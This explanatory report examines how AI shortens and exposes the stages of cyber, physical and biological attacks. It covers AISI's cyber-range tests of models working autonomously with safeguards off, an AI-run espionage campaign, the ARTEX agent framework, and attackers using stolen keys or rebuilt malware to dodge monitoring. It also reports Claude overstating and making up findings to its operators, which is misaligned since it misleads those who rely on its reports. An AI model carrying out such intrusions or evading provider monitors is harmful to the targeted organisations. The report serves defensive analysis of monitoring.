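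Finally, the team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that required the skills needed at these bottlenecks. The challenges came from a company called Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The model could enter up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

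| Stage | Average share of an attack's cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 | 11% |
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 | 30% |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 | No figure |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 | 6% |
| Installation | 3% | 2 | 40% |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 | 40% |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 | No figure |

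The last column is approximate, because the challenges tested skills that match the stages only loosely. The 30% is for writing malware. Both 40% entries are the same figure, for staying hidden, a skill that matters most in those two stages. The costs are also rough. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert estimated the costs, and a second commented on the estimate. One very expensive case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the last stage's share from 11% to 18%.

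The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are now out of date. The model made simple typing errors and kept trying small variations of something that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers any breakthrough capability, and that AI at the time mostly added speed and scale. They listed the time AI takes compared with people working without it as a possible measurement, but they published success rates, which don't show how much time an attacker would save.

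The resource figures are less outdated. Reconnaissance and weaponization, the two stages that the victim can hardly see, together took 55% of the resources. An AI system that did both without using any resources would more than halve the total an attack needs. It would not shorten the visible stages, so, as with faster planning in the invented plot, defenders would have as much time as before after the first alarm. They would probably have to respond more often, since attacks that need fewer resources are likely to be more common.

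But the provider of a hosted model can see these two stages. Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so DeepMind's team could study what known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had asked it. AI therefore makes some of this work easier to see when attackers use hosted models.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whole attacks instead of separate skills. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must complete a many-step intrusion on its own. According to AISI, its earlier ranges start when the attacker first has access to the network. They therefore concentrate on movement inside the network, which the kill chain compresses into its last stage.

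In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the full attack has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed a second range, according to AISI.

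AISI had already raised its estimate of how fast models were improving. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can do, measured by the time human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, models could do tasks almost three times as long after a year, and at the second, almost six times as long. Newer models then exceeded the February projection too.

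AISI spent five months working with the American security firm SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The earlier ranges had a weak path planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a network with no planted path.

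On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

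AISI gave the models a goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen none of this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An attacker who can build tools during an attack has less need to reuse old ones.

AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of this length would take more than four days one after another, so several must have run at the same time. A human team can work on only a few networks at a time, but someone with access to such a model and a few thousand dollars could attack 20 at once.

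### The conditions of the test

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the same models. A mistake in setting up the range also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first taking over the machines on its outer edge (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They might have succeeded without the mistake, but the stage they skipped would have taken time and might have set off an alarm, so the 15.4 hours is probably somewhat too short.

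The network was also unusual in that it was small, had no real users, and did not rely on the cloud services that most organisations now use. AISI had to leave out one group of security features because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. A run ended when the model gained control of the research part of the network, but a real thief would still have had to find and copy the valuable files.

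Some of the test conditions may have made the result look less serious than it is. AISI says better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could each improve on these results. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy, which followed much of the standard security advice and had none of the forgotten old machines that companies tend to accumulate.

Nobody was defending the network, which is the condition that matters most for the interception window. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, so the models had to get past some software, but it had no security team and no person or AI system to follow up an alarm. According to AISI, the earlier ranges had neither defenders nor defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

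### What 15 hours means for defenders

The Zero Energy test therefore measured how long the work takes and what it costs, but not how likely a security team would be to notice it, which also affects the interception window.

Software does most of the monitoring on a network and checks every event, so a short intrusion is about as likely to set off an alarm as a long one. Fast activity might even stand out more. But a fast intruder leaves defenders less time between the alarm and the damage.

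Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an intruder leaves ten traces at equal intervals, the last just as the attack succeeds, and that software has a 10% chance of detecting each one. The chance of at least one alarm is then 65%, no matter how fast the intruder works. The table shows the chance of an alarm in time to stop the attack for three run lengths from the Zero Energy test.

| Length of the intrusion | Response takes 8 hours | Response takes 1 hour |
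|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra, median) | 57% | 61% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, median) | 34% | 61% |
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest) | 0% | 57% |

From one model to the next, a team that needs eight hours to respond becomes much less able to stop an attack, while a team that needs one hour is almost unaffected. The eight-hour team can't stop the fastest run even if the first trace sets off an alarm. Eight hours is not especially slow. If an alarm goes off at six in the evening and nobody reads it until nine the next morning, 15 of the 15.4 hours have passed.

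This makes automatic responses attractive, since software can disconnect a suspicious machine in seconds, but a false positive may shut down something the business needs. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its agent breaks something, while an attacker in the same position loses a few dollars. Martin reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

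Like GAO's 12 hours, the 15.4 hours is the time taken and doesn't show how much time AI saved. Skilled people need 20 hours for The Last Ones, but that network is much easier than Zero Energy. An expert team might need three days for Zero Energy, or it might need weeks, in which case the time saved would be dramatic.

### Tests that include detection

Some tests do measure whether an intruder can stay hidden. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which supplied DeepMind's challenges, has tested GPT-6 Astra on similar kinds of task. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% both on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It averaged 59% on longer attack scenarios, up from 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But on evasion, which means working without setting off detection systems, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol.

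If that result holds up, it is good news for defenders, because the newer model seems much better at breaking in but no better at hiding. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it finished. The evidence is thin, though, because the evasion score comes from a small part of a set of 22 challenges, and a model that evades detection software may still be noticed by an experienced analyst. Developers may also have put less effort into training models to hide than into training them to write and debug code, in which case stealth could improve quickly once someone trains for it.

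Real security teams have also been tested against human attackers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sends its own staff to break into the networks of organisations that run critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two of these exercises, in which CISA's teams gained extensive control of both networks. One organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other's noticed nothing. Geller (2026) also reports on the contrast in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*.

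Two organisations are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show how much the missing figure can vary. For the organisation that noticed nothing, it makes no difference whether an intruder takes 15 hours or 15 weeks, because it can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. The other organisation did respond, so it could lose a lot if a faster attacker finished before its response took effect.

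The organisation that caught the first intrusion was still compromised. This may be consistent with the claim that breaking one stage stops the attack, because testers sometimes get a fresh start after being caught so that the exercise can go on. A real attacker can also start again, and doing so is cheap with a model that costs $168 a run. If defenders stopped nine in ten attempts, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once, for about $3,400. In the kill chain framework, each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to learn, but only if they notice it.

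A better test would run Zero Energy again with a staffed security team that does not know when the attack will come. It would record when the first alarm goes off, when somebody acts on it, and how far the model has got by then. Repeating the test with human intruders would show whether AI shortens the time available to stop an attack or makes the attacker easier to notice. Such a test would cost far more than $168, mostly in salaries.

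### Hosted and downloadable attackers

When a model carries out the intrusion, as in the ones on Zero Energy, the provider can halt the attack by suspending the account, at least until the attacker finds another model. This can take seconds and does not have to wait for the police. In a physical attack, the plotter would still have the plan after a suspension. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about 73 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. No reviewer could read that much in 15 hours, but software could scan it. AISI's test did not measure how well this would work, because it ran with the safeguards off.

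None of this applies to open-weight models. AISI found in 2025 that they trailed the best models by six to ten months, and later that the gap had narrowed, but it warned that they might not match the jump that began with Mythos Preview. If they keep up, by about autumn 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can beat Zero Energy. Attackers already find weaker open models useful. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap, and that none of the weaknesses these attacks exploit are new.

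## An AI-run espionage campaign and the speed of intrusions

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the simulated company, which, unlike many real targets, had no security staff to notice the intrusion. By the time of that test, AI agents had been attacking real networks for more than a year.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's shorter summary says it does so with "high confidence", but neither document gives the evidence.

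### Hours of AI work and minutes of approval

The report divides the campaign into six phases: target selection, reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery, credential harvesting and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others), data collection, and documentation. Human operators picked the targets. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, a share that Anthropic estimated from the pace, number and pattern of requests. The operators had to make perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to start exploiting a weakness or which data to take.

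That share gives a rough limit on the time saved. If people would otherwise have done all the work at their own pace, and AI did its part instantly, the remaining 10% to 20% would still take as long as before, so an intrusion could be at most five to ten times as fast. The real gain was smaller because Claude's part took time too. In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator needed five to 20 minutes.

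Approvals therefore added little delay as long as somebody was available to give them. Claude could also work on several targets at the same time, which the limit of five to ten doesn't account for. Anthropic says reconnaissance took a fraction of the time human hackers would have needed, but doesn't say what fraction. A day after publication, the company corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The attackers had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

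### What Anthropic and the victims could see

This campaign is one of the better examples of AI use exposing an attack to a new observer. Anthropic could see activity against many targets, whereas each victim saw only its own network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 30 victims has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in time. There is a 79% chance that at least one of them does, but on average only one or two would protect themselves, and the rest would benefit only if someone warned them. A company that hosts the attackers' model can cut them off from all 30 targets after a single alarm.

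Anthropic still needed time to understand the activity, because each task looked legitimate on its own and only the sustained pattern eventually revealed the attackers. The investigation took ten days, during which the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. If one account was not banned until the tenth day, its owner would have had time for dozens of database thefts at the pace in the example above.

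Anthropic doesn't give the date the campaign began or the dates it banned each account and warned each victim. Without these dates, readers can't work out how long the interception window was or how much of it the company used.

A ban also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a network. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could stay in the victims' systems without using Claude. At that point Anthropic could no longer see the intruders, and the victims had to find and remove them. Anthropic doesn't say in its report whether any victim had noticed the intrusion before it warned them.

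### The model's errors and the missing evidence

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down by an unknown amount. Trying false credentials may also have caused failed logins that the victims could notice.

Attackers have since automated some of this checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a criminal's system that retests its agents' findings before adding them to a report. Based on the Zero Energy test, newer models also seem to need less correction.

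The 2025 report does not name the victims or include *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as internet addresses that organisations can look for in their own records. Withholding the names is easy to defend, but without the traces it is hard for outsiders to confirm the campaign or find more victims. There may have been few distinctive traces to publish, because the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the report's advice to use AI for defence.

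A similar complaint followed the September 2026 report. The National (2026) quotes an unnamed X user who wrote that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". An anonymous post is weak evidence of what security experts think, but the objection is reasonable. The newer report partly addresses it by listing indicators of compromise for several cases. It also links one group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group that others had already described, and notes that Microsoft published an account of one of that group's methods in July.

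### Intrusion times in numbers

Most figures on the speed of intrusions come from companies that sell security services and benefit when customers feel short of time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives Mandiant's figures for earlier years. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures how fast criminals spread inside a network. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon on how long organisations take to fix flaws.

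| What the figure measures | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from a patch to attackers' use of the flaw | 63 days (2018–19), 32 days (2021–22), 5 days (2023) | 7 days before the patch (2025) | SC Media; Kutscher |
| Average time from first entry to spread | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) | CrowdStrike |
| Median time from first entry to hand-off to another criminal group | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) | Kutscher |
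| Median time from first entry to detection | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) | Kutscher |
| Average time to fix a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days | Center for Internet Security |

The 48 minutes comes from CrowdStrike's statement that attackers were 65% faster in 2025 than in 2024. The average of minus seven days means attackers often use a flaw before the vendor has released a fix. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could pull that average down a lot, so it doesn't describe a typical flaw.

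CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, for flaws with public attack code, 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the code's release. This percentage counts incidents rather than flaws, so one widely exploited flaw can strongly affect it. Some of the activity may also be people testing the code. In the first 24 hours after the release of one flaw in April, about 94% of events were related to tests based on the public code.

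In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws sooner and let them postpone less dangerous ones, warning that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* reports that the new deadline is three days. That is far shorter than 43 days, but still longer than the 48 hours in which CrowdStrike saw most exploitation.

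### Was AI the cause?

Much of the acceleration began before AI could run an intrusion. The average time to exploit a flaw fell by 58 days between 2018–19 and 2023, and another 12 days by 2025. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten these times further, but says the pattern predates the most advanced models.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the drop from eight hours to 22 seconds to a change in how criminal groups work together. Criminals who break into networks used to sell their access on underground markets. Now they more often work directly with another group and install its tools during the first intrusion, which they can do without an AI model.

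CrowdStrike credits AI with the faster spread from one machine to others. It also says that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89% in 2025. However, its announcement doesn't compare the speed of intrusions with and without AI, so the two trends could have occurred in the same year without one causing the other. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and blames most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures.

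Verizon's researchers take a similar view of the increase in exploited flaws, attributing it more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Verizon (2026) found that such flaws started 31% of the breaches in its data. All these judgements use data from 2025, so they are limited evidence about the models and tools that attackers had by late 2026.

While attackers got faster, the median time to detection rose by three days, largely because Mandiant handled more cases of espionage and of North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. The median in both groups was 122 days, so an intruder's extra speed hardly matters for those victims. Mandiant's figures probably make victims look slower than they are, because an organisation that stops an intrusion within an hour has little reason to hire outside investigators.

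Late detection is still useful against spies who want to stay for months, because it ends the theft even though it can't undo it. According to Mandiant, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom. Warnings from AI companies to their users' victims would add to the 34%, and might shorten the 122 days considerably.

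### Faster attacks and stolen accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, the approach used in the 2025 campaign has spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to lone activists. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. Nearly all of them involved models less capable than Anthropic's best.

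In one case, a criminal went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A third attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The report gives no times for comparable attacks without AI, but says that campaigns of this kind would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, AI saves attackers time and also means they need fewer accomplices who might reveal the plan.

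A Russian espionage group used AI to check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the group's agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This undercuts the kill chain's assumption that intruders reuse their tools. Anthropic says attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can introduce them, but it doesn't report how long the rebuilding took. Defenders can still look for behaviour, such as one account suddenly copying thousands of files, which is harder to change than a program's code.

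The same report shows how AI companies can lose the ability to link one attacker's activity across many targets. Criminals steal the keys that legitimate customers use to access Claude, so the activity appears to come from those customers. One activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and another attacker used a single key for about three weeks. A provider may then see several customers behaving slightly oddly instead of one user attacking several organisations. It can still disable a stolen key, but doing so may interrupt the rightful owner's business and won't stop an attacker who has more keys.

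### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, open-source software that turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands for AI agents. Attackers can run it without an account with its maker. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer released it in July for authorised security testing, and criminals were using it by August. The developer took it down on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

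Nobody can monitor or recall the tool itself, but it has no AI model of its own. It sends requests to models such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek's, and the company hosting the model could notice and refuse them. The attackers' systems that researchers examined most often used DeepSeek's models, and the FBI says the most popular of these have no observable safeguards against requests presented as security testing. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no hosting company can notice or refuse the requests.

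Some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The FBI links the tool to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions, and to an attack on customers of a cloud backup service. According to one copy of the warning, the backup attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customers, but the version reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

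CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) later warned of "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It says that tools like ARTEX add speed and scale but no new techniques. CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The FBI issued another warning on 5 December but identified no culprits and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). These warnings show that attackers use such tools, but not how often the attacks succeed or how long they would take without AI.

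ARTEX does produce a lot of unusual traffic, which defenders can notice. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, writes that its users "trade stealth for speed". Whether that trade helps the attacker or the defender depends on how quickly the defender responds. Suppose again that an intruder leaves ten evenly spaced traces. Each trace has a 10% chance of being detected if the intruder is quiet and a 20% chance if the intruder is noisy. The table gives the chance of an alarm early enough to stop the intruder.

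| Intruder | Response takes 8 hours | Response takes 1 hour | Response takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, finishes in 15.4 hours | 34% | 61% | 61% |
| Noisy, finishes in 3 hours | 0% | 74% | 87% |
| Noisy, spreads to other machines in 29 minutes | 0% | 0% | 83% |

A team that responds within an hour does better against the noisy three-hour intruder than against the quiet one. A team that takes eight hours has no chance against the noisy intruder. An hour is also too slow to stop an intruder who spreads within 29 minutes, so software will probably have to act before a person has read the alarm.

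### Faster defence

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, after which staff can review what happened. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that an executive order prescribes for AI.) Revoking one credential seems a sensible place to start because it is usually easier to reverse than shutting down a hospital's computers. CISA suggests deciding in advance who may take which containment measures, and practising them. Both steps could save hours and don't require AI.

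Security software has already stopped some attack steps automatically. The FBI's November warning describes it blocking ARTEX users who tried to reach the servers that control accounts across a network.

Defenders also use AI to investigate. Anthropic says its staff relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. The investigation took ten days, and the company doesn't estimate how long it would have taken without Claude. Mandiant says security teams use AI to get more done but doesn't measure the effect on response time. A useful comparison would give the same alarms to teams with and without AI, and record how soon each team contained the intruder and how often it shut down something harmless.

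False positives may become more common as companies adopt AI agents for ordinary work. CrowdStrike found that AI agents on its customers' systems now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. A harmless agent that tries several ways into a database can look much like an intruder, so analysts have more leads to sort through just as they need to decide faster.

AI can also help defenders find flaws to fix before an attack. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects, according to Anthropic. Fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. The Center for Internet Security cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, while the time to fix them completely rose from 32 days to 43. Some programmes that pay people to report flaws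 have closed because they couldn't handle the backlog. Finding flaws faster makes defenders safer only if somebody also writes, tests and installs the fixes. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers while some machines still lack the fix.

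## What the cases share and where monitors can act in time

The table compares the three kinds of attack step by step. "Newly visible" means a company running a hosted model can see something that few outsiders could see before. The ratings in brackets show the strength of the evidence.

| Kind of step | Physical attacks | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Probably shortened (weak); newly visible (strong) | Shortened (strong for written tasks); newly visible (weak) | Shortened (moderate); newly visible (strong) |
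| Planning | Probably shortened (weak); newly visible (strong) | Probably shortened (weak) | Shortened (moderate); newly visible (strong) |
| Finding helpers | Sometimes removed (weak) | No direct evidence | Partly removed (moderate) |
| Obtaining materials | Unchanged (weak) | Probably unchanged (weak) | Little to obtain, with or without AI |
| Hands-on work | Mostly unchanged (weak) | Cell culture shortened by days (moderate); full sequence unchanged (weak) | Shortened (moderate); newly visible (strong) |
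| Carrying out the attack | Unchanged (moderate) | No direct evidence | Shortened (moderate) |

Many of the ratings are low because hardly anyone measured how long a step takes without AI. The biology studies are the main exception, since they had comparison groups. There is little doubt that models can do the hands-on work of a cyberattack, because they have done it in tests and against real organisations. It is less clear how much sooner they finish than skilled people would.

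AI seems to have removed a step only in the row on helpers. But that row matters a lot, because in a quarter of the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came from somebody looking for help or training.

### Software and the physical world

The main difference between the columns is that a cyberattack can run almost entirely in software, while physical and biological attacks require someone to carry out physical steps, such as waiting for a delivery, keeping cells alive or travelling to a target.

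Suppose AI makes all work at a keyboard ten times as fast. In the invented six-step plot, defenders who detect the plot as planning ends would still have the 30 days of practical work to respond. But an intrusion that took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours would take about an hour and a half, and every stage would be shorter, including the time left to respond after the first alarm.

The main worry with physical and biological attacks is that nobody will notice them. Software may well detect a cyberattack, but people may still respond too late. Failure also has much milder consequences for an intruder than for a bomber, who may be injured or arrested. The intruder can try again and only has to pay for another run.

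The gap between the columns could narrow if laboratory robots that take instructions from AI systems become common.

### Four questions about a monitor

Four questions help to judge whether a monitor is likely to stop an attack.

1. Must the attacker still take the step that the monitor watches?
2. Does detection leave enough time to respond?
3. Can the monitor tell the signal from lawful use?
4. Is someone obliged and able to act?

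A monitor needs favourable answers to all four questions. If each answer were favourable in 80% of plots, independently of the others, all four would be favourable in only 41%.

Sellers of explosives ingredients in the EU come closest in theory. Most bomb-makers have to buy something, often well before the attack. Few private customers have a reason to ask for restricted chemicals, and sellers must by law report suspicious transactions. However, these sellers fail the first question for many attacks because the attacker doesn't need to buy from them, as in the Pirkkala stabbing or any shooting by somebody who already owns a gun. DNA sellers can act early, because most of the laboratory work comes after the order, but they generally have no legal duty to screen.

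Network defenders are best placed to see an attack, because an intruder has to enter the victim's network whichever AI model they use, and whether or not anyone is watching that model. Timing is their weak point, since a team that takes eight hours to respond may be too late. It is also getting harder to tell an intruder from a harmless AI agent. Defenders have a strong reason to act because the network is theirs, but a small company may have nobody on duty at night.

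Relatives and friends often have months in which to act. They also have information that no software has, such as whether the person has just lost a job or has always talked like this. An attacker doesn't have to tell them anything, but about half of the shooters in the FBI's study revealed their intent to somebody. Relatives and friends do worst on the fourth question, because they usually have no duty to report and may not know whom to call or what will happen to the person if they do. If plotters start confiding in chatbots instead, relatives and friends will also do worse on the first question.

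AI companies can see early steps, which usually leaves plenty of time to act, as it did in Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge. But attackers can plan without a hosted model, and reviewers struggle to tell a plan from a novel or a fantasy. A company can suspend an account in seconds, but whether it tells the police depends mostly on its own policy. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) reports two voluntary referrals by Anthropic within six weeks, with no published threshold for either. One concerned a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. In December a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against planning gun violence (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026), which adds pressure but creates no duty.

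AI companies could improve on some of these answers. The main proposals are for them to look for patterns across many chats, share warnings with each other, check who is using sensitive models, and offer help that doesn't involve the police.

### Patterns spread over many chats

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists watching how a user behaves over time as one possible safeguard. This can expose a user whose individual messages all pass the filters. But human review is slow, and it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading privacy or flagging harmless research.

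Whether a system flags a plot in time depends heavily on how far back it checks. Suppose a plotter gives one weak warning sign a week, and four signs trigger a review. A system that counts only the past two weeks will never reach four. One that counts the past eight weeks will reach four by day 28, when the attacker in the invented plot still has 52 days to go. But the longer window may also flag a crime writer who gives one sign a week, and it requires the company to keep and search two months of everybody's chats.

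According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when it sees signs of possible violence across a user's recent chats. This limits the help a plotter gets, but it would do more to help intercept an attack if the same signs also triggered a review of the account.

A company that relies on its model's refusals as a warning may miss risks that build over a long conversation. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten chatbots with prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and scored about 1,800 replies for risk on a scale from one to five. The average score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over only ten turns. The chatbots did not become meaningfully more protective as the prompts moved closer to real-world action.

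The study was about radicalisation and scored the replies without testing whether anyone at the companies noticed. Still, if a chatbot gradually stops objecting to what a user writes, a monitor will have fewer refusals to count. A separate program that reads the user's messages, whatever the chatbot answers, would avoid this problem.

### Warnings between AI companies

A user banned by one company can open an account with another the same day, and the second company won't know about the ban. Plotters can also use several services from the start, as Boko Haram's units did. If every company reviews an account after ten worrying requests, no company will review a plotter who makes four on each of three services, even though the total is 12.

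The largest American AI companies already have a way to share warnings, but they designed it for a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025. It lets them share information about flaws in models, including ways around safeguards, about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and about "threats", meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them. Threats would probably include spies tricking a programming agent into attacking companies, but probably not a teenager describing a shooting to a chatbot.

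The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange information on security flaws and collections of ways around safeguards, and have used what they learned to make their models safer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. In May its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The makers of Grok and DeepSeek, two of the six chatbots that Boko Haram used, were not members.

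The companies can also share information about suspicious use when they want to. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. They have a much stronger commercial reason to catch a competitor than to warn a rival about a violent user.

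They also have decent reasons to hesitate. Sharing must comply with privacy and competition law, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. If one company wrongly flags someone, that person could lose access to every major chatbot. Companies could reduce that risk by sharing only the cases they have already referred to the police. For OpenAI, that would have meant a little over 200 cases in the third quarter, a manageable number. But it would have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whom OpenAI banned but did not refer to the police.

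Social media companies have an older arrangement, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). It had nearly 40 members at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025* (2025). Its Incident Response Framework helps them deal with the online side of attacks in the physical world. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) says that a recent revision improved information sharing. Members seem to use the framework mainly once violence has occurred, when it is too late to intercept the attack. But the companies already have contacts with each other, and using these to share earlier warnings might be easier than setting up a new system.

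### Identity checks for sensitive models

Some companies give their most capable models only to approved users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. This keeps out some people with no good reason to use such a model and leaves far fewer users to monitor. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of users would produce 12 million false alarms among OpenAI's 1.2 billion users. Among 10,000 approved users it would produce 100, few enough for someone to phone each person flagged.

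The Frontier Model Forum points out that vetting can fail because applicants can fake credentials, approved people can change jobs, and some insiders will misuse access they obtained honestly. Manual checks are also hard to scale, and strict requirements may exclude small organisations that would use the model for defence. Anyone using a stolen key also bypasses the check.

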